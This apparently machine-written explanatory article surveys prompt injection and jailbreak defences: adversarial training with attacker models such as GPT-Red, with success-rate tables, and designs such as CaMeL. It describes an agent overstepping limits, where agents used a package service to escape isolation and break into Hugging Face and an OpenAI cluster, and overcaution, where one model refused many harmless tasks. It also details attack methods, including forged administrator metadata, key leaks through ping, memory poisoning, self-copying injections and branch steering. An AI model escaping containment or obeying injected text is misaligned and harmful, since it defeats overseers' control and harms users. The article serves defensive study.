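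Claims about whole AI systems need similar care. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary, sufficiently general AI system is aligned. This doesn't rule out proofs about a particular system. Amer and colleagues point out that engineers have verified an operating-system kernel, although no procedure can verify every program.

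Cryptographers have long accepted protection that is breakable in principle. Anyone can break a typical cipher with a 128-bit key by trying all 2¹²⁸ keys, but at a trillion keys a second this would take about 10¹⁹ years. Cryptographers rely on the cipher because years of analysis have found no practical shortcut. Language models lack that assurance because attackers keep finding shortcuts. But the impossibility theorems don't show that a cheap attack will always exist. They would apply equally whether a system cost $58 or millions of dollars to jailbreak, although that difference matters greatly for stopping criminals.

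Amer and colleagues recommend that rules for AI systems state a tolerated error rate for a specified use and attacker, instead of demanding that a system never produce a certain kind of content. They also identify a case where an exact guarantee is possible. A monitor that can see and stop every action before an agent takes it can block everything on a list of forbidden actions, because it doesn't have to predict what the agent will do.

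## Does training against automated attackers make models robust?

Despite the impossibility theorems, developers can still make attacks rarer and harder to carry out, and the most direct way to try is to train the model on attacks. Several of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke involved training on a fixed list of attacks. Full adversarial training generates new attacks throughout training.

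### Minimising the worst case

Researchers usually write adversarial training as a minimum–maximum problem, a form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues popularised for image classifiers in 2017:

min_θ E_x [ max_{a ∈ A(x)} L(θ, x, a) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x is a task such as summarising Omar's mail, and A(x) is the set of texts that an attacker could insert into it. The loss L is large when the model does what the attacker wants and small when it does its job, and E_x is the average over tasks. The inner maximum selects the most damaging text for each task, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights so that this text does as little damage as possible.

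The most damaging attack text depends on the model's weights, so it changes during training. Suppose Omar's assistant obeys 60% of fake notices that its task is finished and 30% of fake messages from an administrator. Training on fake notices might cut the first figure to 5%. The fake administrator messages would then be the worst attack, and training on another thousand fake notices would do little to stop them. The developer has to search for attacks again on the updated model.

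With images, a few gradient steps usually find a change close to the worst possible one. Nobody can compute the maximum loss over every possible email, so developers rely on an attacker model that finds some of the attacks that work. If the attacker keeps using one trick, the measured loss can fall almost to zero while a worse attack goes unnoticed.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defenders learn at the same time. Wallace and colleagues describe a loop with these steps:

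1. The program picks a task, such as a web search or a coding job, and one of the defenders.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in a tool's response, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as leaking a password.
3. GPT-Red tries out drafts on the defender, reads the results and submits a final attack.
4. The program checks the attack, and gives no reward if it breaks the rules on what an attacker may change.
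5. The defender carries on with its task, with the attack in place.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieved its goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the attack and completing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Because the defender must complete the task, it can't earn its reward by refusing to open the mail.

For jailbreaks, a judge scored how close the defender's answer came to the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red tried to raise that score, while the defender tried to lower it. The program rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden material and only asked the defender to translate it, for example.

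In a smaller experiment, the attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist a trick, and recovered when the attacker found another. The resulting defenders resisted unfamiliar attacks better than those trained against an attacker with fixed weights. But with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against several defenders with different strengths reduced this problem. In a run with nine defenders, attacks written for one didn't always work on the others, so the attacker had evidently learned to look for individual weaknesses.

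### Tests of the attacker

Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios on a copy of the 2025 arena for indirect prompt injection, compared with 13% for people, although it had not trained on those scenarios. Part of its lead came from testing drafts on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the people when it had to submit a single untested attack, and much better when it could query the target first. Wallace and colleagues also warn that people may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't.

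GPT-Red then attacked Vendy, an AI agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red had to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, get Vendy to order something worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It practised on a simulation, then achieved all three goals on the real machine by using fake metadata that made its message seem to come from a trusted administrator. Most criminals wouldn't have such a good simulation, but the test shows that an attack developed on a simulated system can work on the real one.

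### The effect on GPT-5.6

OpenAI began training its models against attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors with GPT-5.2, and used the finished GPT-Red for GPT-5.6. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model of four months earlier. Wallace and colleagues report that it failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Attacks that forge the model's own reasoning worked about 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and about 4% of the time on GPT-5.6.

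The 0.05% figure is for attacks placed in the user's message, written by an attacker model that had supplied GPT-5.6's training examples. It is much weaker evidence about indirect injections such as the stranger's email. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 with indirect injections on the copy of the arena, just under 4% worked.

Wallace and colleagues also ran harder tests of whether the training carried over. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and held out the stronger half for testing, along with some datasets and the whole subject of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. The resistance clearly carried over only in part, though the researchers had chosen difficult attacks, so the results don't mean that ordinary injections often succeed. The model resisted every human-written attack in a set from the arena,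 after a person corrected one grading error.

### Does the resistance extend to other attackers?

OpenAI wrote both the attacks and most of the tests above. Results from other groups are less favourable, as the table of success rates for indirect injection shows.

| Attacker | Attempts allowed | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 1 | 3.77% | 3.32% | 2.94% |
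| Gray Swan | 15 | 20.0% | 30.4% | 43.9% |
| Curriculum-trained attacker | 10 | 7.3% | 45.0% | 93.8% |

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's figures, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives Gray Swan's. In Gray Swan's test, a single attempt succeeded against Sol 3.1% of the time, which is close to OpenAI's figure. But the latest round of training made almost no difference on this benchmark, where attacks on GPT-5.5 had succeeded 20.8% of the time after 15 attempts. One possible reason is that GPT-5.5 had already been trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors.

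Claude Opus 5 did much better, at 2.0% after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, citing Anthropic's system card, that none of the attacks in 129 browser scenarios worked on Opus 5. Comparisons between companies need some care because, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out, Gray Swan trained its automated attacker, Shade, against Claude models. If Gray Swan used Shade for this benchmark, the attacks may have suited Claude's weaknesses, though Anthropic may also have trained Claude on similar attacks.

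The last row of the table comes from Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, a follow-up to PISmith. They first trained a small attacker model directly against Luna and Terra. None of its attacks worked, so it learned nothing. If each attack works with probability s, a group of K attacks contains both successes and failures, which the attacker needs in order to learn, with probability

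1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ

With groups of 16, this is about 81% when one attack in ten works, but only 0.16% when one in 10,000 does.

Yin and colleagues therefore trained their attacker first against GPT-5-nano, which it could sometimes beat, then against Luna and finally Terra. The attacker now succeeded within ten attempts in 93.8% of test cases on Luna and 45.0% on Terra. When they started with GPT-4o-mini instead, the success rate on Luna was only 1.4%. The attacker trained on Terra also worked on models it had not been trained against, including GPT-6 Luna, a successor, where it succeeded in 47.3% of cases. On Sol, which it had not been trained against either, it succeeded in 7.3%.

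Both outside tests rank Sol as the most robust of the three and Luna as the least, while OpenAI's figures show the reverse order. OpenAI's gaps are under one percentage point and may be due to chance, but they did not indicate that Luna would be so much easier for outsiders to break. Perhaps Luna and Terra learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack without learning to ignore instructions in tool output more generally.

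Attacks can succeed even more often in an unfamiliar setting. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra on tasks that link software to physical actions, with injections hidden in emails, vendor updates and the output of device drivers. Between 82% and 91% of the injections worked. The sample was probably tiny, since those percentages match 9 and 10 successes out of 11, but any rate near these is far above 4%.

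GPT-Red has kept finding new kinds of attack. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that in September OpenAI disclosed injections that agents copied into their own emails and files, which could let the injections spread like a computer worm. This happened only in simulations. OpenAI plans to train future models against such attacks, so the min–max cycle continues after a model goes on sale.

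### Joint training on a smaller scale

Few outsiders could afford to repeat OpenAI's experiment, but Bullwinkel and colleagues tried a small version in June 2026, using GRPO for both attacker and defender. They updated the two in turn, ten steps at a time. The defender, Qwen2.5-7B, faced jailbreaks and also harmless requests, because the minimum–maximum formula by itself has a useless solution, which is to refuse everything. Its training maximised

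average of (1 − A) on harmful requests + average of H on harmless ones

where A measures how far the attack succeeded and H how helpful the answer was, both from 0 to 1.

When both models began untrained, the defender soon dominated, because resisting a clumsy attack is easier than inventing a good one. The researchers therefore trained the attacker alone first. The table shows the results alongside those of AdvGame, a rival method that learns by comparing pairs of answers. WildJailbreak contains jailbreaks and harmless prompts that resemble them, DAN contains role-play jailbreaks, and XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous.

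| Training of the defender | WildJailbreak attacks that worked | DAN attacks that worked | Harmless WildJailbreak requests refused | XSTest requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 85.9% | 39.3% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| GRPO, 7B attacker | 31.7% | 25.7% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| GRPO, 14B attacker | 21.2% | 24.0% | 11.2% | 6.4% |
| AdvGame, 7B attacker | 8.5% | 10.3% | 5.6% | 18.8% |

The larger attacker produced a more robust defender, but that defender also refused 11.2% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, so Bullwinkel and colleagues overstate the result when they describe compliance as preserved. Nearly a quarter of the DAN attacks still worked. The researchers suspect this is because the attacker had settled on a few ways of framing a request, so the defender's training included little that resembled DAN.

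Google had described a similar cycle for Gemini in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The company continuously ran adaptive attacks against successive versions of Gemini and trained Gemini 2.5 on injections from those attacks. Google generated the attacks with search methods such as TAP, whereas OpenAI also trained the attacker's weights. A few months later, Nasr and colleagues still broke Gemini 2.5 Pro easily with their search. Gemini 4 Argon has proved much more robust, although nobody outside Google can tell how much of that is due to adversarial training.

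### When a larger collection gives a weaker defence

In November 2026, *PIPETTE* tested whether training on more successful attacks makes a model safer, using two published attacker-training methods, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried three kinds of attack that neither copy had seen. They repeated this with Llama-3.1-8B and with two training methods, reinforcement learning on the agent's own attempts and imitation of the actions it takes when not under attack. The table gives the success rate of the most effective attack on 40 tasks, and the share of 97 ordinary tasks that each agent completed. Before training, Qwen completed 61.9% of the ordinary tasks and Llama 40.2%.

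| Model and training method | Hijacked: RL-Hammer's collection | Hijacked: PISmith's collection | Tasks completed: RL-Hammer's collection | Tasks completed: PISmith's collection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 54.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 29.9% | 25.8% |
| Llama, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 15.5% | 16.5% |

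The larger collection produced the more vulnerable agent in three of the four comparisons. Both agents in each comparison had some training, so this doesn't mean that training made them easier to hijack than before. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that the largest gap is 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them. The other three gaps are only one or two tasks each, and one of them favours PISmith. In the comparison with the largest gap, the agent that resisted better also completed fewer ordinary tasks, so some of its resistance may have come from doing less. The experiment shows that a larger collection doesn't necessarily help, but it is weak evidence that one does harm.

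*PIPETTE*'s explanation is more convincing than the raw comparison. PISmith and RL-Hammer both encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. PISmith rewards less predictable text, and reduces that reward once attacks begin to work. RL-Hammer rewards differences between whole injections, and its developers found that the attacker could earn this reward by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. Thousands of working injections might therefore contain only a few distinct tricks.

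To check, the researchers had a language model describe how each injection diverted the agent, and condensed the descriptions into a list of basic strategies. They then scored from 0 to 1 how well the list explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. If an attacker kept discovering useful strategies, its score should have kept rising. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.2, and PISmith's stalled or fell after the first two of nine checks. PIPETTE's own attacker, which gets extra reward for strategies not yet on the list, reached about 0.6. Its training lowered this score for its own new attacks, but the test used attacks from elsewhere, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

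Agents trained by the full PIPETTE method resisted nearly all fixed attacks. Attackers that revised their injections over roughly 250 attempts succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks. PIPETTE also trains the agent differently, so this robustness can't be attributed entirely to more varied attacks.

### Refusals and unfinished work

A model facing a jailbreak attempt only has to refuse, but an agent that finds an injection in a user's mail still has to summarise the rest. Training can easily teach the agent to give up on the task instead. In the *PIPETTE* experiments, imitation training gave the lowest hijacking rates on both models, but Llama then completed only about 16% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%. Such an agent would be hard to hijack partly because it fails at most tasks.

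Reinforcement learning did less harm to the agent's performance on ordinary tasks, since the agent earned its reward only by completing the task. But the reward was a single yes or no for the whole job. An agent that ignored the injection but stopped too early scored zero, the same as one that sent the customer list to a stranger, and the score didn't show which mistake it had made. PIPETTE instead gives feedback on individual tokens, reinforcing those that serve the user's task. Zorz reports that Qwen completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks after training with this method, up slightly from 61.86% before.

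Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-5.6's normal abilities were unaffected and that its robustness didn't come from refusing legitimate requests. They tested for this, but their announcement gives no figures.

### Does longer reasoning help?

A model that reasons before acting has a chance to notice that an instruction came from an email. In several of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.6 identifies the injected text as malicious in its reasoning, then carries on with its task. But OpenAI ran its comparisons at roughly the same high reasoning setting, so they don't show whether more reasoning improves robustness.

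*When Coding Agents Get Arms* provides the most direct evidence on reasoning effort. Attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded more often as effort increased, from 72% at low effort to 75% at medium and 94% at high. These totals include openly harmful requests from users, which the model carried out every time at the highest setting. Indirect injections succeeded at similar rates at every setting. Perhaps the extra reasoning mostly made the agent better at finishing whatever task it had accepted. The model never refused or asked for confirmation at any setting, so it apparently wasn't using the extra reasoning to question the task.

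In the 2026 arena, by contrast, switching reasoning on made Kimi K2 slightly harder to attack. But reasoning also gives attackers something new to imitate, and an attack using forged reasoning succeeded against GPT-5.1. What a model has learned to reason about probably matters more than how long it reasons. PIPETTE trains its agents to check before each action whether it serves the user's request, which is more useful than carefully planning how to carry out an attacker's instructions.

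Attackers can use more computing power at run time too. In experiments by OpenAI and by Jain and colleagues, attackers did better by revising their drafts than by making the same number of independent attempts.

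## Can system design limit the harm when a model is fooled?

Training makes successful attacks rarer but hasn't eliminated them. System designers can also assume that a model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, and limit what the attacker can gain when it does.

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, compare limiting the harm from a fooled model to the way an operating system handles programs. The operating system checks each request to open a file or use the network against a policy and refuses any that break it, without trying to work out whether the program can be trusted. They want agents to have a similar check, called a reference monitor, that every action must pass and that the model can't bypass.

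### Giving the agent less to misuse

The principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. An assistant that only summarises mail, for example, doesn't need permission to send it. The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to a phone app. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions in advance, but a user may ask an agent for something different every hour.

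Permissions can also allow more than they appear to. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent needed human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not for "ping", which checks whether another computer is responding. Instructions hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and leak them through the address lookup that ping performs. Even correct permissions may not be enough. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent is allowed to send email, an attacker can make it put confidential data in a plausible message.

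Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a quick test. Within a single session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes text from untrustworthy sources.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Omar's assistant can read mail from strangers, see private data and send mail to anyone, which is why a stranger's email can make it forward the customer list. The travel agency could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from private data, or let it send mail only to approved recipients. If a job needs all three abilities, Meta recommends having a person approve the agent's actions or using another reliable check.

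The rule is easy to apply, but each of these options has gaps. An injection that copies itself into outgoing mail, like those OpenAI found in simulations, would come from a colleague the assistant trusts. Starting a new session may not help if the agent has long-term memory. In an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, a malicious web page or document planted instructions in the app's memory, and the app then sent all the user's later conversations to the attacker. An agent that can't send anything can still mislead its user, for example by leaving an urgent message out of a summary. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover false information in an agent's answers.

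### Choosing the actions before reading the mail

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The paper describes several designs intended to achieve this, each with a different loss of flexibility.

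In the most restrictive design, the model only picks actions from a fixed list and never sees their results. A shop's chatbot might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or open the password settings. Text in a product review can't hijack the chatbot because the model never reads it. But the developer has to think of every useful action in advance, which gives up much of the benefit of using a language model.

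A more flexible agent writes a plan before it reads anything untrusted, then sticks to it. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to his boss, the plan is to read the calendar and send one email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third step, but it can still change what the email says. Some plans also include tools that are dangerous in themselves. An agent that plans to find and move some files could be tricked into moving confidential ones to a public folder.

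When a job involves many documents, the agent can give each document to a separate copy of the model that has no tools and may answer only yes or no. Suppose Omar wants all of this month's invoices sent to the accounts department. A malicious file can fool the copy that reads it into counting it as an invoice, but it can't affect how the agent treats the other files.

Willison proposed a more general version in 2023, with two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and can't use tools. Each of the quarantined model's answers is stored under a name, which the privileged model can use to pass the answer on without reading it. For example, it can have "summary 1" displayed on Omar's screen.

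### How CaMeL tracks data

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich found a weakness in the two-model design and built CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the weakness with an example from their paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The quarantined model reads the notes to find the address. If an attacker has tampered with them, it may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the document there without seeing the address.

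Suppose that Omar makes this request, that the document is a price list for staff only, and that a supplier who attended the meeting can edit the notes. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. The privileged model reads Omar's request and descriptions of the available tools, but no notes, files or mail. It writes a short program to fetch the notes, extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it.
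2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the notes without showing them to the privileged model.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns the two answers in a fixed format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the labels record where the value came from and who may read it. The address gets a label showing that it came from the notes, and anything the program derives from it inherits that label.
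5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. Here, the policy allows a document to go only to people who may read it.
6. Bob works at the agency, so the interpreter sends him the price list. If the address belonged to someone else, it would block the message or ask Omar to approve it.

The table shows what the supplier could achieve by changing the notes.

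| Change to the notes | Two models without labels | CaMeL with this policy |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an instruction to forward the customer list | No effect, because the plan has no such step | No effect |
| Replaces Bob's address with the supplier's | The supplier gets the price list | The interpreter blocks the email or asks Omar |
| Replaces the document's name with that of another staff document | Bob gets the wrong document | Bob gets the wrong document |

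CaMeL stops the second attack without having to recognise it as an attack. Even if the quarantined model is completely fooled, the label still shows where the address came from. This is a big advantage over filters and adversarial training, which an attacker can often defeat with new wording. The third attack still works because the rules allow sending a staff document to Bob.

The design can also improve privacy. Extracting an address is much easier than writing a plan, so a small model on Omar's own computer could do it. The company that runs the privileged model would then see his request but not his notes.

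### What the protection costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a similar share of tasks. A later test by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found a larger drop in task completion. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents, coordinated by another agent, and ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attack tests on each of five models, with and without CaMeL in every agent.

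| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks that worked without CaMeL | Attacks that worked with CaMeL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0% |

CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, but GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only about half as many tasks when using it. Fable 5's figures are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks. On the other 45 tasks, CaMeL lowered its completion rate only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

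Most of the failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan too early. An ordinary agent can fetch another file if it turns out to need one halfway through, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths already in its program. The privileged model also has to write code for data it can't see, so the researchers had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance.

The evidence is mixed for Peters-Gill and colleagues' suggestion that more capable models cope better with these restrictions. On a second benchmark, about maintaining industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score by only 5.4 percentage points, but it lowered Fable 5's by 21.4 points, a larger drop than the much older GPT-4.1 had.

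The table probably understates the value of CaMeL's restrictions against an attacker who adapts, because the attacks were fixed. CaMeL looks least useful for the two strongest models, which resisted nearly all these attacks without it, but GPT-5.5 did much worse in Gray Swan's test, which allowed 15 attempts. CaMeL restricts an agent's actions in ways that don't depend on how persuasive the attack is.

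The researchers also switched off the data policies, because any choice of policy would have been arbitrary. The results therefore show what a fixed plan achieves on its own. An attack that replaced Bob's address would have worked with the policies off. Policies would give better protection, but they would also block some legitimate actions or interrupt the user more often.

### When one agent instructs another

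The few attacks that got past CaMeL in this test exploited the way the agents communicated. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate the problem with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asks them to send a colleague a Slack message summarising the job applicants. One agent reads the applicant database, where an attacker has hidden an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent never shows this instruction to its privileged model, but it puts the summary, which contains the instruction, into a written request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its own privileged model reads the hidden instruction and adds the email to its plan.

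The remedy is to send instructions and data separately. The coordinating agent can write "send the attached text to Julie", but its interpreter prevents it from including anything from the database in that sentence. The summary is sent as a labelled value that the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. With this separation, none of the attacks worked on any of the five models. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the extra drop in task completion modest, which is fair for the industrial benchmark, where it averaged 3.2 points. On the modified AgentDojo, it averaged nearly 9 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's completion rate fell from 42.3% to 26.8%.

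### When the agent has to look at a screen

Planning ahead is especially hard for an agent that operates a computer with mouse clicks, because the screen's contents aren't known in advance. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with branches for every situation it could predict, such as a cookie notice covering the page. A quarantined model then identified from the screen which situation applied. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks.

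Foerster and colleagues tested this on 109 tasks that an unprotected agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed. The protected version completed 57% of them at least once in five attempts, but only 28% on the first. The higher figure applies only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. The protected agents used about 1.9 times as many tokens as unprotected ones. A variant that planned one step at a time used nearly 30 times as many, because the privileged model had to process the history again at every step.

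Attackers can also exploit the branches. If an advertisement imitates a cookie notice, the quarantined model may report a cookie notice, and the agent then clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website. Every action was in the original plan, but the attacker chose which branch the agent followed. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to check the first, but versions of the attack got past both checks. Labels help little here because a policy can't easily distinguish a harmless click from a harmful one. The same click might close a notice or confirm a payment, depending on what is under the cursor.

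### Tests of other designs

Designs that restrict an agent's actions have also done fairly well in independent tests. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an adaptive attacker against ten defences. The attacker learned only whether each injection worked, which is more realistic than the detailed feedback in Nasr and colleagues' study. PIGuard, a filter, had blocked every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but the adaptive attacker succeeded 28% of the time. Five defences had stopped almost all the fixed attacks on this agent. Of these, only Progent, which limits tool calls to those the task needs, also held up against the adaptive attacker. Most of the ten defences either let many attacks through or made the agent much less useful.

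Attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the choice of action open. If Omar asks his assistant to pay a particular bill, a policy can forbid every other action. But if he asks it to do whatever an email says, the email's author decides the task, and no defence can compare the agent's actions with what Omar wanted. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) advises users of the browser not to tell its agent to review their emails and take whatever action is needed.

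*INFUSE* (2026) reports worse results. A defence modelled on CaMeL hardly changed the attack success rate, and Progent reduced the agents' usefulness by 64–75% on three of four models. But this version of CaMeL had no quarantined model or interpreter and only checked commands just before they ran, using rules based on the user's request. *INFUSE* limits its conclusions to its own adaptations. Still, the result suggests that developers who copy CaMeL's final check without the separation that makes it effective may get little protection.

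Companies have mostly described looser limits in their own products. Atlas has a logged-out mode and is designed to ask for confirmation before making purchases or sending emails. Claude Code combines permission rules with a model that assesses each action. It also offers an optional sandbox, an environment that restricts what programs can reach. According to the security company Sophos, the sandbox in OpenClaw, another agent, is also optional. OpenClaw's documentation describes that sandbox as imperfect.

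Christodorescu and colleagues examined 11 real attacks on agent products. By their classification, all 11 involved a failure to control where information went, but only six involved excessive permissions. This supports adding data labels to permissions, although the researchers chose the cases to illustrate their argument.

### What these designs leave unprotected

None of this stops a jailbreak. CaMeL trusts the user, so if Omar asks for a fake bank notice, the privileged model is supposed to act on his request. Only refusal training, filters and account monitoring can help against that. CaMeL also can't protect Omar if he copies malicious text from a website into his request.

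Attackers can also cause harm using only permitted actions. If Omar asks the assistant to answer a stranger's email, the stranger is a legitimate recipient. A hidden instruction might make the quarantined model include confidential details in its draft, perhaps encoded in characters that don't appear on screen. Labels can prevent this only if someone has correctly marked those details as private.

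Writing the policies may be the hardest part. A colleague would understand "Don't share sensitive data", but software needs exact definitions of which data is sensitive and who counts as an outsider. A language model could translate the agency's wishes into exact rules, but it might make mistakes, or an attack could manipulate it. Christodorescu and colleagues want a way to check such translations, which they say is still an unsolved research problem.

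Labels can become too restrictive as data mixes. A language model combines everything it reads, so it is safest to assume that its output depends on all of it. If an assistant summarises 50 emails, only someone allowed to read all 50 may see the summary, and one untrusted email makes the whole summary untrusted. After a few such steps, the policy may block nearly everything. Users then need exceptions, and deciding who can safely grant them is an old problem in computer security.

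The checking software can also have faults. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can miss indirect influence. If a program chooses between two trusted values based on the contents of an untrusted email, the result may keep its trusted label even though the email determined it.

A more serious failure happened at OpenAI during internal training and tests with some of the models' safeguards switched off. The company had separated its agents from one another and restricted their internet access, but they could all use a service for downloading software packages. Without direction from an outside attacker, the agents used this service to communicate and to reach the wider internet. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. Some researchers conclude that system design can't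 contain sufficiently capable models. Christodorescu and colleagues reply that the package service was a gap in the checks, and that better checks would have closed it. They are probably right about this case, but the incident also shows how hard it is to find every gap before a capable agent does.

### People who approve too readily

Many of these designs ask the user when the software can't decide. This works only if the request for approval comes from outside the model. Omar switched off his assistant's confirmations with a fake developer message because the rule requiring them was just a sentence in the system prompt. A stranger's email might do the same.

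A system that reliably asks the user for approval before an agent acts can prevent serious harm. In one of OpenAI's tests, an attacker model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the Atlas agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. If the user had been shown the letter and asked to approve it, the user would have stopped it.

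People stop reading approval requests when they get too many. Suppose Omar gets 50 requests a day and one in 10,000 is malicious. He would see a malicious one about every 200 days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. Debenedetti and colleagues list this kind of fatigue among CaMeL's limitations. Willison adds that experts are vulnerable too, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

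Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that reviewing an email is fairly easy on a large screen but much harder through a voice assistant. Even a careful reader can't see data hidden in invisible characters. Asking users for approval less often would help. Labels make this possible by letting the software approve routine actions itself, provided its policies are good enough to identify those actions.

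### Can prompt injection be solved?

Almost nobody in this debate expects a complete solution soon. In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that prompt injection may never be fully preventable the way SQL injection can be. SQL injection makes a database run an attacker's text as a command, and developers learned to prevent it only after years of breaches. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to their products, and advises them to focus on limiting the damage with safeguards that don't rely on a language model.

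Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. It said the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult, but it expected to keep reducing the risk by finding attacks and training against them. Meta calls prompt injection an unsolved weakness of all language models, and offers its Rule of Two for use until models can reliably detect and refuse such attacks.

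The designers of the more secure systems are also cautious. Debenedetti and colleagues say in their paper that CaMeL does not solve prompt injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include some of CaMeL's designers, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They are more hopeful about agents built for particular jobs, which can work without many of the abilities an attacker would misuse.

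These positions are more compatible than they sound, because David C and OpenAI are mainly describing a model that reads instructions and data together, while CaMeL's guarantee covers only which actions the surrounding system can take. The main disagreement is over how much usefulness to give up for such a guarantee. Atlas is meant to do almost anything a person can do in a browser, and a strict plan would rule out much of that. OpenAI wants people to be able to trust its agent as they would a competent colleague who knows about security. Willison considers this kind of protection inadequate if it works only 99% of the time, because attackers will look for the other 1%. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.
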